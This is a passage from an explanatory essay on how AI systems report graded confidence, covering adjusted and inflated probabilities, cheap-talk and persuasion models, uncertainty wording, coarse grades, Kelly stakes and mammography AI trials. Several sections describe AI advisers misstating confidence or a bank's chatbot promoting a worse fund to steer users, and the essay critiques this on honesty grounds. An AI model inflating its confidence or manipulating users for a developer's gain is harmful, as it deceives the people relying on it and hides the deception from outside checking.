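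Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, base their adjustment on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

*p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues took γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. At that value, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. They therefore reversed the calculation, showing a 79% chance as about 90% so that it would feel like 79%.

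In one test, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the AI's estimate that the borrower would repay. Ordinary recalibration hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. Adding the prospect-theory adjustment to recalibrated predictions raised the correlation between ratings and predictions, while people's reported trust in the AI stayed the same.

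A closer match between ratings and forecasts doesn't mean better decisions. In the loan task, a rating of 5 earned ten cents if the borrower repaid and lost ten cents if not, while a 4 earned or lost five. To earn as much as possible, a participant should have given a 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not and a 1 otherwise. Those ratings would have matched the forecasts less closely than ratings that rose step by step. The rain task had no single right answer, because the best choice depended on how much each person minded getting wet. A buyer who puts the adjusted figure into the Kelly formula stakes 80% of her money, instead of about 58%, on a 79% chance and loses about 30% of the possible growth.

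*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a benefit from the opposite adjustment. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the chance that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the true answers. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each one, and finally judged 180 alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy of about 94%. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

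Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated when working alone. The reliability term of their Brier score, which measures calibration error, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. When people in this group stated 90%, the cell was a blast only about two-thirds of the time at the start and about three-quarters of the time by the end. They had learned to be less certain in general, but became no better than the other groups at telling which cells they should be more certain about. The calibrated AI's near-certainty suited its 94% accuracy, but it was a poor example for people to follow because they were right only about 70% of the time themselves.

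Inflated confidence figures helped people while they were using an accurate AI, and understated figures helped novices after the AI was no longer available. No single adjustment can serve both purposes. Both benefits also depended on a particular weakness in the people who saw the figures.

### What happens when users adapt

Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments never learned which answers were right, so they could not notice that the confidence figures were inflated. The researchers acknowledge that people might adapt over time. If users learn to discount the figures, as Li and Steyvers found, the right amount of inflation will change as they learn.

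Suppose a lot's true chance of paying off is 60%, at even odds, and the AI's stated chance is either 60% or 70%. The table shows the results for three buyers with different habits.

| Buyer's habit | Stake and growth per round if the AI states 60% | Stake and growth per round if the AI states 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the figure literally | 20%, +2.0% | 40%, −0.2% |
| Stakes half the Kelly amount | 10%, +1.5% | 20%, +2.0% |
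| Has learned to subtract ten points | 0%, no growth | 20%, +2.0% |

Inflating the confidence figure helps a buyer who habitually stakes too little, but only until she notices the inflation and adjusts for it. It harms buyers who take the figure literally, including anyone who feeds it into a spreadsheet or another program. The bottom row also shows why a developer can't easily stop inflating. Buyers who have learned to subtract ten points keep doing so once the figures are accurate, and they miss good lots until they stop.

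### Advisers who gain when people follow them

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer wants what is best for the user. An adviser who earns a commission on every purchase has a reason to exaggerate, so a user who knows about the commission has grounds to doubt the advice. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. All of them will claim to be good, so the firm learns nothing from their answers.

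Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where the interests of adviser and user partly differ. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*, because the adviser faces no penalty for a false statement. Suppose a lot's true chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The buyer acts on her best estimate of it, but the adviser wants her to act as if the chance were ten percentage points higher. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the chance she acts on and the one they want her to act on.

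The adviser can't credibly report exact figures, because he wants the buyer to act on a chance ten points higher than the true one. If she believed his figures, he would report 60% as 70%. If she learned to subtract ten points, he would report 80%, and so on up to 100%. But he can credibly report whether the chance is "below 30%" or "above 30%". If the buyer believes him, she acts on the middle of the range he reports, 15% or 65%. When the true chance is 20%, he wants her to act on 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he truthfully reports "below 30%". When the true chance is 40%, he wants her to act on 50%, which is closer to 65%, so he truthfully reports "above 30%". At exactly 30%, he wants her to act on 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%, so he has no preference between the two reports.

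The same reasoning works for any number of grades. Let *e* be the adviser's bias, and let *m* be the boundary between a range that starts at *x* and the next one, which ends at *z*. The buyer acts on (*x* + *m*)/2 or (*m* + *z*)/2. At the boundary, the adviser's preferred action *m* + *e* must lie halfway between these, so

4(*m* + *e*) = *x* + 2*m* + *z*, which gives *z* − *m* = (*m* − *x*) + 4*e*.

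Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which limits how many ranges can fit between 0 and 100%.

| Adviser's bias | Largest number of grades | Range of the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 74% to 100% |
| 5 points | 3 | 47% to 100% |
| 10 points | 2 | 30% to 100% |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0% to 100% |

The top grade always covers the widest range of probabilities. That is the worst place for imprecision if someone sizes her stakes by the adviser's grades, because most of her capital growth comes from the strongest recommendations. Even an adviser with a bias of one percentage point can't credibly distinguish a 75% lot from a 95% one, though at even odds the Kelly stakes are 50% and 90% of her capital. An adviser who always wants her to stake more, whatever the true chance, can't credibly convey anything.

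Crawford and Sobel prove that under standard assumptions all such communication takes this form, and that with some further assumptions the user does better as the adviser's interests come closer to hers. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that these graded outcomes exist and confirms the theorem.

Anyone who records the outcomes can expose an AI developer's exaggerations, so the developer's claims are not quite cheap talk, in which false statements carry no penalty. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a channel on which the adviser does face a penalty for false statements. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the model approaches cheap talk. A published calibration record can therefore protect users only if a bad record hurts the developer.

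A forecaster with a good calibration record can still steer its users. Feng and Tang (2025) ask in *Persuasive Calibration* how a self-interested forecaster would use a small permitted calibration error when the user takes its figures at face value. In the simplest version of their model, where the forecaster's gain depends only on what the user does, the forecaster does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and reporting those in the middle accurately.

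A small calibration error can change what people buy. Suppose half of all lots have an 80% chance of paying off, the other half have a 50% chance, and the buyer breaks even at 60%. If the seller's AI gives accurate probabilities for the stronger half but puts the weaker half at just over 60%, its ECE is about 0.05, lower than any language model achieved in the text-sorting tests. Yet a buyer who relies on those probabilities will take every lot and lose an average of 17 cents per dollar spent on the weaker ones.

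The seller may not need any calibration error. If the weaker half had a 40% chance, the AI could report 60% for every lot and be perfectly calibrated. Leaving out a few weak lots would lift the figure just above break-even, and the buyer would take the rest for almost no average gain. With separate figures for the strong and weak lots, she would have bought only the 80% lots and earned 33 cents on the dollar. Feng and Tang note that with no permitted error, their problem becomes the standard economic model of persuasion, in which a sender chooses what to reveal. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration (2025)* treats decision calibration, a guarantee tailored to the user's choices, as the condition for a credible forecast, and computes the credible forecast that serves the sender best. A user who wants protection from a self-interested adviser should therefore ask about resolution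 as well as calibration.

### Disclosing the adviser's interest

The cheap-talk model assumes that users know the adviser's bias and allow for it, but real users may not. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, report an experiment from the University of Bayreuth in which people chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Once a person had decided how much to invest, one fund paid more whatever the market did. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted a randomly chosen fund. Some people saw the chatbot as a neutral adviser, while others learned that it came from their bank, which would receive a bonus depending on their choice.

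| Advice | Chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it | Chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The disclosure made no clear difference. With about 300 people in each group, the disclosure might still have changed choices by a few percentage points, but not by enough to cancel an effect of nearly 30 points.

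If the bank is equally likely to profit from either fund, its recommendation alone gives no information about which is better. People who followed it anyway chose the better fund about 63% of the time on average, almost the same as people without advice. The chatbot therefore gave whoever wrote its instructions control over the decision, without improving the average choice. Bad recommendations swayed people even on a choice that most got right without advice. Among people whose investment made the fund with the lower management fee the better one, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did so when either chatbot promoted the other fund.

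The disclosure didn't say which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so people couldn't tell in which direction to correct. Even a more specific disclosure may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which explicit labels on sponsored products didn't significantly weaken a chatbot's influence. The Bayreuth participants also made only one choice, with no results to learn from, and the chatbot persuaded them with arguments instead of a probability. Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendations themselves: a firm shouldn't recommend a product when an equivalent one always pays more, unless the firm can document a reason specific to the customer.

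### The honesty objection

An AI that reports 90% confidence when the evidence supports 79% gives the user false information, even if it improves her decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their adjusted AI can mislead people, and say the method isn't ready for practical use. Li, Yang and colleagues ask whether developers should be allowed to make such adjustments, since the same technique could push users into choices that harm them.

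Defenders of adjustment can reply that a stated confidence should be judged by the belief it produces. If people hear 90% as 79%, stating 90% when the true figure is 79% gives them the right idea, much as a translator departs from the literal words to keep the meaning. This is a serious argument for the prospect-theory adjustment, which is meant to give an accurate impression. It works less well for general inflation, because the goal there is to get people to follow the AI.

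The reply fails when many people read the same number. Nizri and colleagues used a single γ for everyone, although they note that the right value varies with the person and the setting. The adjusted figure misleads anyone who takes 90% to mean 90%, and it introduces errors into any program that calculates with it. Outsiders who check the AI's record will also find it overconfident, and they can't tell whether the figures were adjusted to help users or for commercial reasons.

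One test of whether an adjustment is acceptable is whether it would still work if users knew about it. The cautious display that taught novices better calibration might pass, since a teacher can openly present an example of suitable caution. Inflated confidence that works only when people don't notice it would fail. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* similarly states that its result "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any adjusted signal as separate, with a stated purpose. The buyer could then practise with the adjusted display and use the calibrated probability when weighing her stakes.

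## What form should graded confidence take?

An AI that has a sound probability for a particular lot can report it to the buyer in several forms. The table shows what she can do with each one.

| Form | Example | What the buyer can do with it | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70% chance of a profit" | Compare it with her own break-even, combine it with her own evidence, work out a stake | How much evidence lies behind it |
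| Frequency | "141 of the last 200 similar lots made a profit" | The same, and judge the amount of evidence | Whether this lot is typical |
| Word | "Likely to make a profit" | Rank the lots, if the AI uses words consistently | Which number the word stands for |
| Three-level label | "High confidence" | Sort the lots into three groups | How lots within a group differ |
| Range | "Should fetch $9,000 to $15,000" | Judge the risk at different purchase prices | Which prices in the range are likeliest |
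| Set | "First edition or early reprint" | Rule out other answers and choose what to check | How likely each answer is |
| Suggested stake | "Put in 20% of your money" | Act without doing any arithmetic | Whether it suits her circumstances |

A frequency can be more informative than a percentage if it comes from a real count, because it shows the sample size. If 7 of 10 similar lots made a profit, the standard error of that 70% is about 14 points, compared with 1.4 points if 700 of 1,000 did. An AI that merely rewords 70% as "seven in ten" adds no information and may suggest a track record that doesn't exist.

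### What coarse grades cost

Three labels are easier to read than a hundred percentages, but a buyer who knows only a lot's label has to stake the same share on every lot that carries it. In the approximation for bets near even odds, an error of *x* in the probability costs 2*x*² of growth a round. Suppose the true chances spread evenly over a band of width *w*, and she stakes on the band's average. The squared error then averages *w*²/12, so she loses

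*w*²/6.

If she stakes 20% on every lot in a band centred on 60%, her money grows by about 0.020 a round. Exact figures would add 0.0017 to that if the band is 10 points wide, and 0.010, or about half as much again, if it is 25 points wide.

The formula understates the loss near certainty. Between 90% and 100%, exact figures would add about 0.010 a round, six times as much as they would between 55% and 65%. A scale with few grades should therefore have its narrowest grades at the top.

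A few grades provide most of the benefit of a finer scale. Suppose an AI recommends lots to a buyer on even terms, their true chances of success are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the buyer knows the success rate for each grade.

| Grades of equal width between 50% and 100% | Share of the possible growth she keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 ("recommended") | 68% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% |

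Knowing what each grade means matters more than having many grades. When the odds are near even, overstating every probability by five points reduces growth as much as replacing exact probabilities with bands 17 points wide. Each of the three grades in the table is about that wide.

Skilled forecasters lose more accuracy from coarse grades because they can make finer distinctions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 forecasts of world events made in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its band and calculated how much this worsened the Brier scores. The table gives the median increase for all forecasters and for superforecasters, the top 2% in each year.

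| Scale from 0 to 100% | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands, with narrow ones at the ends | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 97% chance and it happens, the forecast adds only 0.0009 to the Brier score. Rounding the forecast to 83%, the middle of the top third, raises that to 0.028.

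The first scale in the table, issued by the US Director of National Intelligence in 2015, reserves "almost certain" for 95% to 99%. It has as many grades as the scale below it but preserves far more of the information in superforecasters' estimates, because superforecasters are often close to certain. The best AI forecasting systems now roughly match superforecasters, so reducing their output to "low", "medium" and "high" could discard much of the information in it.

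Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal probability bands at which rounding no longer clearly reduced a forecaster's accuracy. Superforecasters needed 11.3 bands on average. That number depends partly on sample size, because a longer forecasting record can reveal smaller losses in accuracy.

Giving a buyer a band instead of an exact probability loses her nothing if she would do the same thing at every probability in the band. Suppose she can only take or leave lots that cost half her wealth, and she needs at least a 63% chance of success to take one when she stands to gain as much as she could lose. Two grades that meet at 63% would then serve her as well as exact percentages, but they would not serve a buyer who faces other terms.

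### Words that stand for different numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs told President Kennedy in their written report only that the plan had a "fair chance of success". The report's author later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds. If success would have done as much good as failure would have done harm, the invasion was worth attempting only if its chance of success was above 50%. The Chiefs' estimate was 20 points below that threshold, but their wording led Kennedy to believe the chance was above it.

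Language models add to the confusion because they may not use such words the way people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gathered the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. In their table, "tossup" means 50% and "definite" means 99%. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 express confidence in words, and used the table to convert those words into numbers.

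The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and task. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues attribute the uneven results largely to differences in how models and people use the same words. For instance, the models often used "possible" to express much less doubt than people do.

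Their remedy is a separate dictionary for each model. A program searches for the values that best predict which of the model's answers were right, so if answers containing "probably" are right 85% of the time, "probably" comes to mean roughly 85% for that model. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead converts a model's confidence into phrases according to how people read them, based on a 2022 meta-analysis of 35 common expressions.

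Either method could make the words more reliable, but both require a number underlying each word. A developer who has that number can print it beside the word, as Friedman and colleagues recommend for foreign-policy analysts.

### Tone and length

People also read confidence into answers that don't express any. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right. They saw the answer and usually an explanation, but not the model's internal probability.

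People who saw the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities.

The researchers then varied the explanations, which opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to more than a hundred words. People's estimates followed the wording closely and also rose with length, although longer explanations made people no better at spotting wrong answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, but the effect of length is about how people respond to explanations and may well persist with newer models.

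A long explanation can therefore distort the buyer's stake even when the AI's probability is accurate. If the explanation's length and fluency lead her to treat a 60% lot as a 65% one, she stakes 30% of her money instead of 20% and loses about a quarter of her growth.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But in the experiments where people also had to answer the questions themselves, their answers didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People in that position gain little from learning that an answer is doubtful if they must answer anyway, but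 they could gain a lot if they were free to risk less on it.

Expressions of doubt can also help simply by making people rely less on a bad adviser. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. People who saw plain answers got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for people who saw half of the answers begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect (67.9%), which could be due to chance.

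The researchers attached the expressions of doubt to both right and wrong answers, so the phrases didn't help people tell which answers were wrong. People who never saw the AI scored highest, at 74.2%. With a better AI, the same phrases might have done harm.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that separates how a doubt is worded from what it is about. An AI had to pick out the puzzle piece that a person had described. Another 210 people then read recorded exchanges, usually without seeing the AI's board, and said whether they would accept the AI's move. Only 36% of the moves were right.

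| What the AI's message contained | Would accept right moves | Would accept wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message only | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus doubts that the researchers placed on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus doubts based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The doubts had the same wording in both cases. The researchers knew the right answers and placed their doubts on about half of the wrong moves. The AI's own uncertainty identified wrong moves no better than chance in this sample. Compared with the description alone, doubts based on that uncertainty raised people's rejection rate by nearly 19 percentage points for right moves but only about 7 for wrong ones.

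The plain description helped more than those doubts, even though it included no information about confidence, because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Similarly, "70%, because three similar lots sold within a month" may be more useful to the buyer than "70%" alone, if she can look up the three sales.

### How much detail to show

A long answer may contain some claims that are nearly certain and others that are little more than guesses, which a single percentage can't show. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared different levels of detail with 192 people and eight medical questions, of which the AI got four right. One group saw a single score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw individual words shaded according to the model's uncertainty, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

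Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less sure of their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked the internet and the linked sources less, so they relied on the AI more if skipping checks counts as reliance. No display reliably improved people's accuracy.

The researchers computed the scores differently for each display, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences. Shading can also mislead because it reflects how predictable each word was, and a model may assign similar probabilities to two words that are equally true. The buyer needs a probability for the claim her decision depends on, that the lot will sell at a profit, rather than for each word around it.

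Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both the moderate and large amounts improved participants' understanding of the AI and the mental effort the task took, but the large amount didn't make the AI seem more transparent. Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount works best.

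That is a weak basis for choosing the moderate amount. Understanding and mental effort helped explain how appropriately people relied on the AI, but perceived transparency didn't. The finding is also about how much information to show, so it doesn't justify reporting moderate confidence when the evidence supports a higher or lower figure.

### Ranges and sets of answers

A range can describe the probability itself, as in "between 60% and 80%". For a single stake this adds little, because only the average chance matters. But the width can help the buyer decide whether to look further before she buys. If she stands to gain as much as she could lose, a range of 40% to 100% suggests that an inspection could change her decision, while with a range of 68% to 72% it probably won't.

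A range for the sale price is more useful than a single probability of profit. Suppose the AI puts the sale price between $9,000 and $15,000, with a 10% chance of a lower price and a 10% chance of a higher one. If the supplier asks $9,000, the buyer has a 90% chance of at least covering her cost. If he asks $15,000, she has only a 10% chance. She can use the same range for either purchase price, whereas "70% chance of a profit" holds only for the one the AI assumed.

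Ranges can also expose errors that several recommendations share. If a hundred lots each had an independent 60% chance of selling at a profit, about 50 to 70 of them would do so on 19 days in 20. A range of 0 to 75 would show the buyer that the lots tend to fail together, as with the AI that misreads demand one day in five, so she should stake less in total.

When a question has many possible answers, the AI can report a set of them. A common method, conformal prediction, takes past cases with known answers and records the probability the AI assigned to the right answer in each. It then finds a level that 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed, with a small adjustment for sample size. If that level is 6%, the AI lists every answer with a probability of at least 6%. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even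 if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated.

A set of possible answers works well for deciding what to check. A doctor who sees "harmless mole or melanoma" knows which test to order. But she can't tell from the set whether the chance of melanoma is 7% or 45%, which may determine whether she operates.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. Suppose half of the sets contain a single answer, which is right 98% of the time, and the other half contain several answers, which include the right one 82% of the time. The overall success rate is 90%, but a single answer deserves far more reliance than that implies. To decide how much to stake on an answer, the user needs the success rate for sets of the same size, or better still the probabilities themselves.

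Displays that offer several answers don't always help people, either. When Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed people every possible answer to a blurred image, shaded by the AI's confidence, people's accuracy rose with the best AI and fell with the worst. A set of answers without shading would have helped them even less to choose among them.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The available evidence suggests that an AI can admit doubt without losing users' trust, but most of it comes from research on how scientists and officials communicate. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found no effect individually. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws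 in their method. However, most of the studies used invented communicators, so participants had no past experience of the source.

Vague admissions of uncertainty may reduce trust more than precise ones. The Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a numeric range slightly lowered trust in COVID statistics but did not lower trust in their source. Saying that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

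An earlier survey, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, likewise found that error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none. It found no positive effects from reports of disagreement among scientists. In a meta-analysis of 43 articles, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

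There is less evidence about AI, and it is a little less comfortable for developers. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, having the AI express doubt in the first person didn't change how trustworthy people thought it was, but lowered their wish to use it by about a tenth. That reaction is appropriate for an AI that answers yes-or-no questions no better than chance. A developer who earns money from use may still count it as a cost, so users have another reason to prefer figures that somebody else can check.

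### A probability or a suggested stake?

A suggested stake would spare users a calculation that many do badly, as the players who bet on a coin with known odds showed. But the right stake depends on facts that the AI may not have. For example, the AI might put a lot's chance of success at 60%, on even terms, and suggest the Kelly stake.

If the AI assumes the buyer has $100,000, it will suggest $20,000. If she actually has $40,000, that is half her money, and repeating such bets would typically shrink her wealth by about 3% a round. Suggesting "20% of your money" avoids this mistake but not others. She may already have staked 20% on another AI's advice that rests on the same forecast of demand. Her total would then be twice the Kelly stake, and her money would typically stop growing. She may also be as cautious as Samuelson's Harriet, who would stake only 10%.

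A stake is also harder than a probability to check and to combine with other evidence. On even terms, 20% could be the full Kelly stake for a 60% chance or half the Kelly stake for a 70% chance. If the buyer doesn't know which, she can't combine the advice with her own inspection or compare it with past results. She may also halve a stake that the AI has already halved, which would leave her with about 44% of the possible growth. And if the adviser earns a commission that rewards larger stakes, the buyer can use outcomes to detect an inflated probability more easily than an inflated stake, because the adviser can always defend the stake as a matter of taste.

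She can avoid most of these problems if the AI supplies the probability and an ordinary program works out the stake. She would enter her budget, her possible gain and loss, her other commitments and how much risk she wants to take. The program would then show the probability and the stake side by side, and she could change any entry to see the effect. A fixed formula would also guard against the failure in KellyBench, where several AI agents wrote code for Kelly stakes but never ran it.

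In an organisation, the suggested stake can be an action instead of a sum of money. A software company knows what a faulty change would cost it and how long a review takes. It could accept changes above 98% confidence without review, give those between 90% and 98% a quick look, and fully review the rest. Its staff would then need to see only three labels, and would lose almost no useful information, because the boundaries are where the company's best action changes. The company would have to move the boundaries if it switched to an AI whose 98% confidence corresponded to a different error rate.

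## Do graded outputs improve decisions outside the laboratory?

Weather forecasts are probably the graded output that people have acted on for longest. American forecasters have given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s, and the *cost-loss rule* turns that percentage into a decision. Suppose protection costs *C* whether or not it rains, and rain causes a loss *L* to anyone without protection. Going without protection costs *pL* on average, so protection pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

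*p* > *C*/*L*.

This is the break-even formula *A*/(*A* + *B*) again. Someone who protects is worse off by *A* = *C* on a dry day and better off by *B* = *L* − *C* on a wet one.

Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for $400, and rain would otherwise ruin $2,000 of work. Covering it breaks even at a 20% chance of rain. Over 100 working days, an accurate forecaster gives a 10% chance on 60 days and a 45% chance on the other 40, and it rains on 24 days.

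| Builder's habit | Days covered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always covers | 100 | $40,000 |
| Never covers | 0 | $48,000 |
| Covers when rain is more likely than not | 0 | $48,000 |
| Covers when the chance is above 20% | 40 | $28,000 |

A forecaster who said only "rain" or "no rain", whichever was more likely, would never say "rain" here, and the builder would lose $20,000 by relying on him instead of the percentages. A second builder, whose cover costs $1,200, can use the same percentages. He breaks even at a 60% chance of rain, so he should never use the cover.

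The rule counts only the loss that protection prevents. If the cover saves half the concrete, *L* falls to $1,000 and break-even rises to 40%. Covering the concrete also doesn't change whether it rains, so forecasters can check every forecast the next day. Many other forecasts lack this advantage. A judge who acts on a forecast of crime, for example, may change the outcome. The long use of percentages in weather forecasts doesn't by itself show that people decide better with them than with plain verdicts. Trials in medicine and public services have tested the effects of graded outputs more directly.

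### A grade that sets the number of readers

In the breast-screening programmes of Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI's risk grade to decide which scans needed both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read high-risk scans. The risk was in omitting the second reading. The AI also gave radiologists decision support while they read. ScreenPoint Medical makes the AI, and one of its staff co-wrote *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), in which the AI scored scans from 1 to 10.

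The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual screening with two readers. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

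| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 women screened with AI and 93 screened without it, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but didn't establish that interval cancers fell.

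The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer. But sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm, so it is weaker evidence of benefit to patients than a fall in interval cancers would be. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

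The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, scans averaged 1.12 readings instead of 2, so about one scan in eight went to a second radiologist.

The triage rule can explain this saving but probably not the extra cancers detected. High-risk scans had two readers in both groups, and the rule only removed readings from the other scans. The extra detections more likely came from the decision support, or from closer attention to scans the AI rated as risky. MASAI is therefore good evidence that a grade can be used to allocate radiologists' effort without apparent harm, but weaker evidence that the grade itself helped them find cancer.

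### An AI that marks only the clear cases

The German PRAIM study followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The AI scored each scan from 0 to 1, but radiologists saw only its most confident judgements. It labelled about 60% of scans "normal", reserved an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%, and marked nothing on the others.

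The alert appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the scan unsuspicious. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Fixed cut-offs determined what the system showed radiologists, who then chose how to respond.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the software's 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened with AI, so the alerts could account for most of the increase in detection. This count may overstate the AI's contribution, though, if radiologists read less carefully at first because they expected an alert if they missed something. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts they rejected.

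Radiologists also matched their reading time to the AI's marks, although no rule required it. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal, 30 seconds on unmarked scans and 99 seconds on scans with an alert. Some of this difference would exist without AI, because an obviously clear scan takes less time to read.

The cost-loss rule can help decide whether anyone should read the "normal" scans. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these scans, or about one in 7,700. At an average of 39 seconds per scan, reading each one once takes about 84 hours per cancer found. Resolving the alerts would take less than an hour per cancer found, even at five minutes per alert. A clinic should therefore keep reading the normal scans only if finding one more cancer is worth 84 hours of a radiologist's time. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the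 normal scans, cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls.

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI's software, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some used it for normal scans but switched to their usual software for harder ones, partly because the usual software had better viewing tools. The comparison group therefore contained more cancers to find. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI's software and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%. Adjusting for the AI's label and the radiologists involved raised the difference to 17.6%. An upward adjustment makes sense, but it accounts for more than half of the reported gain.

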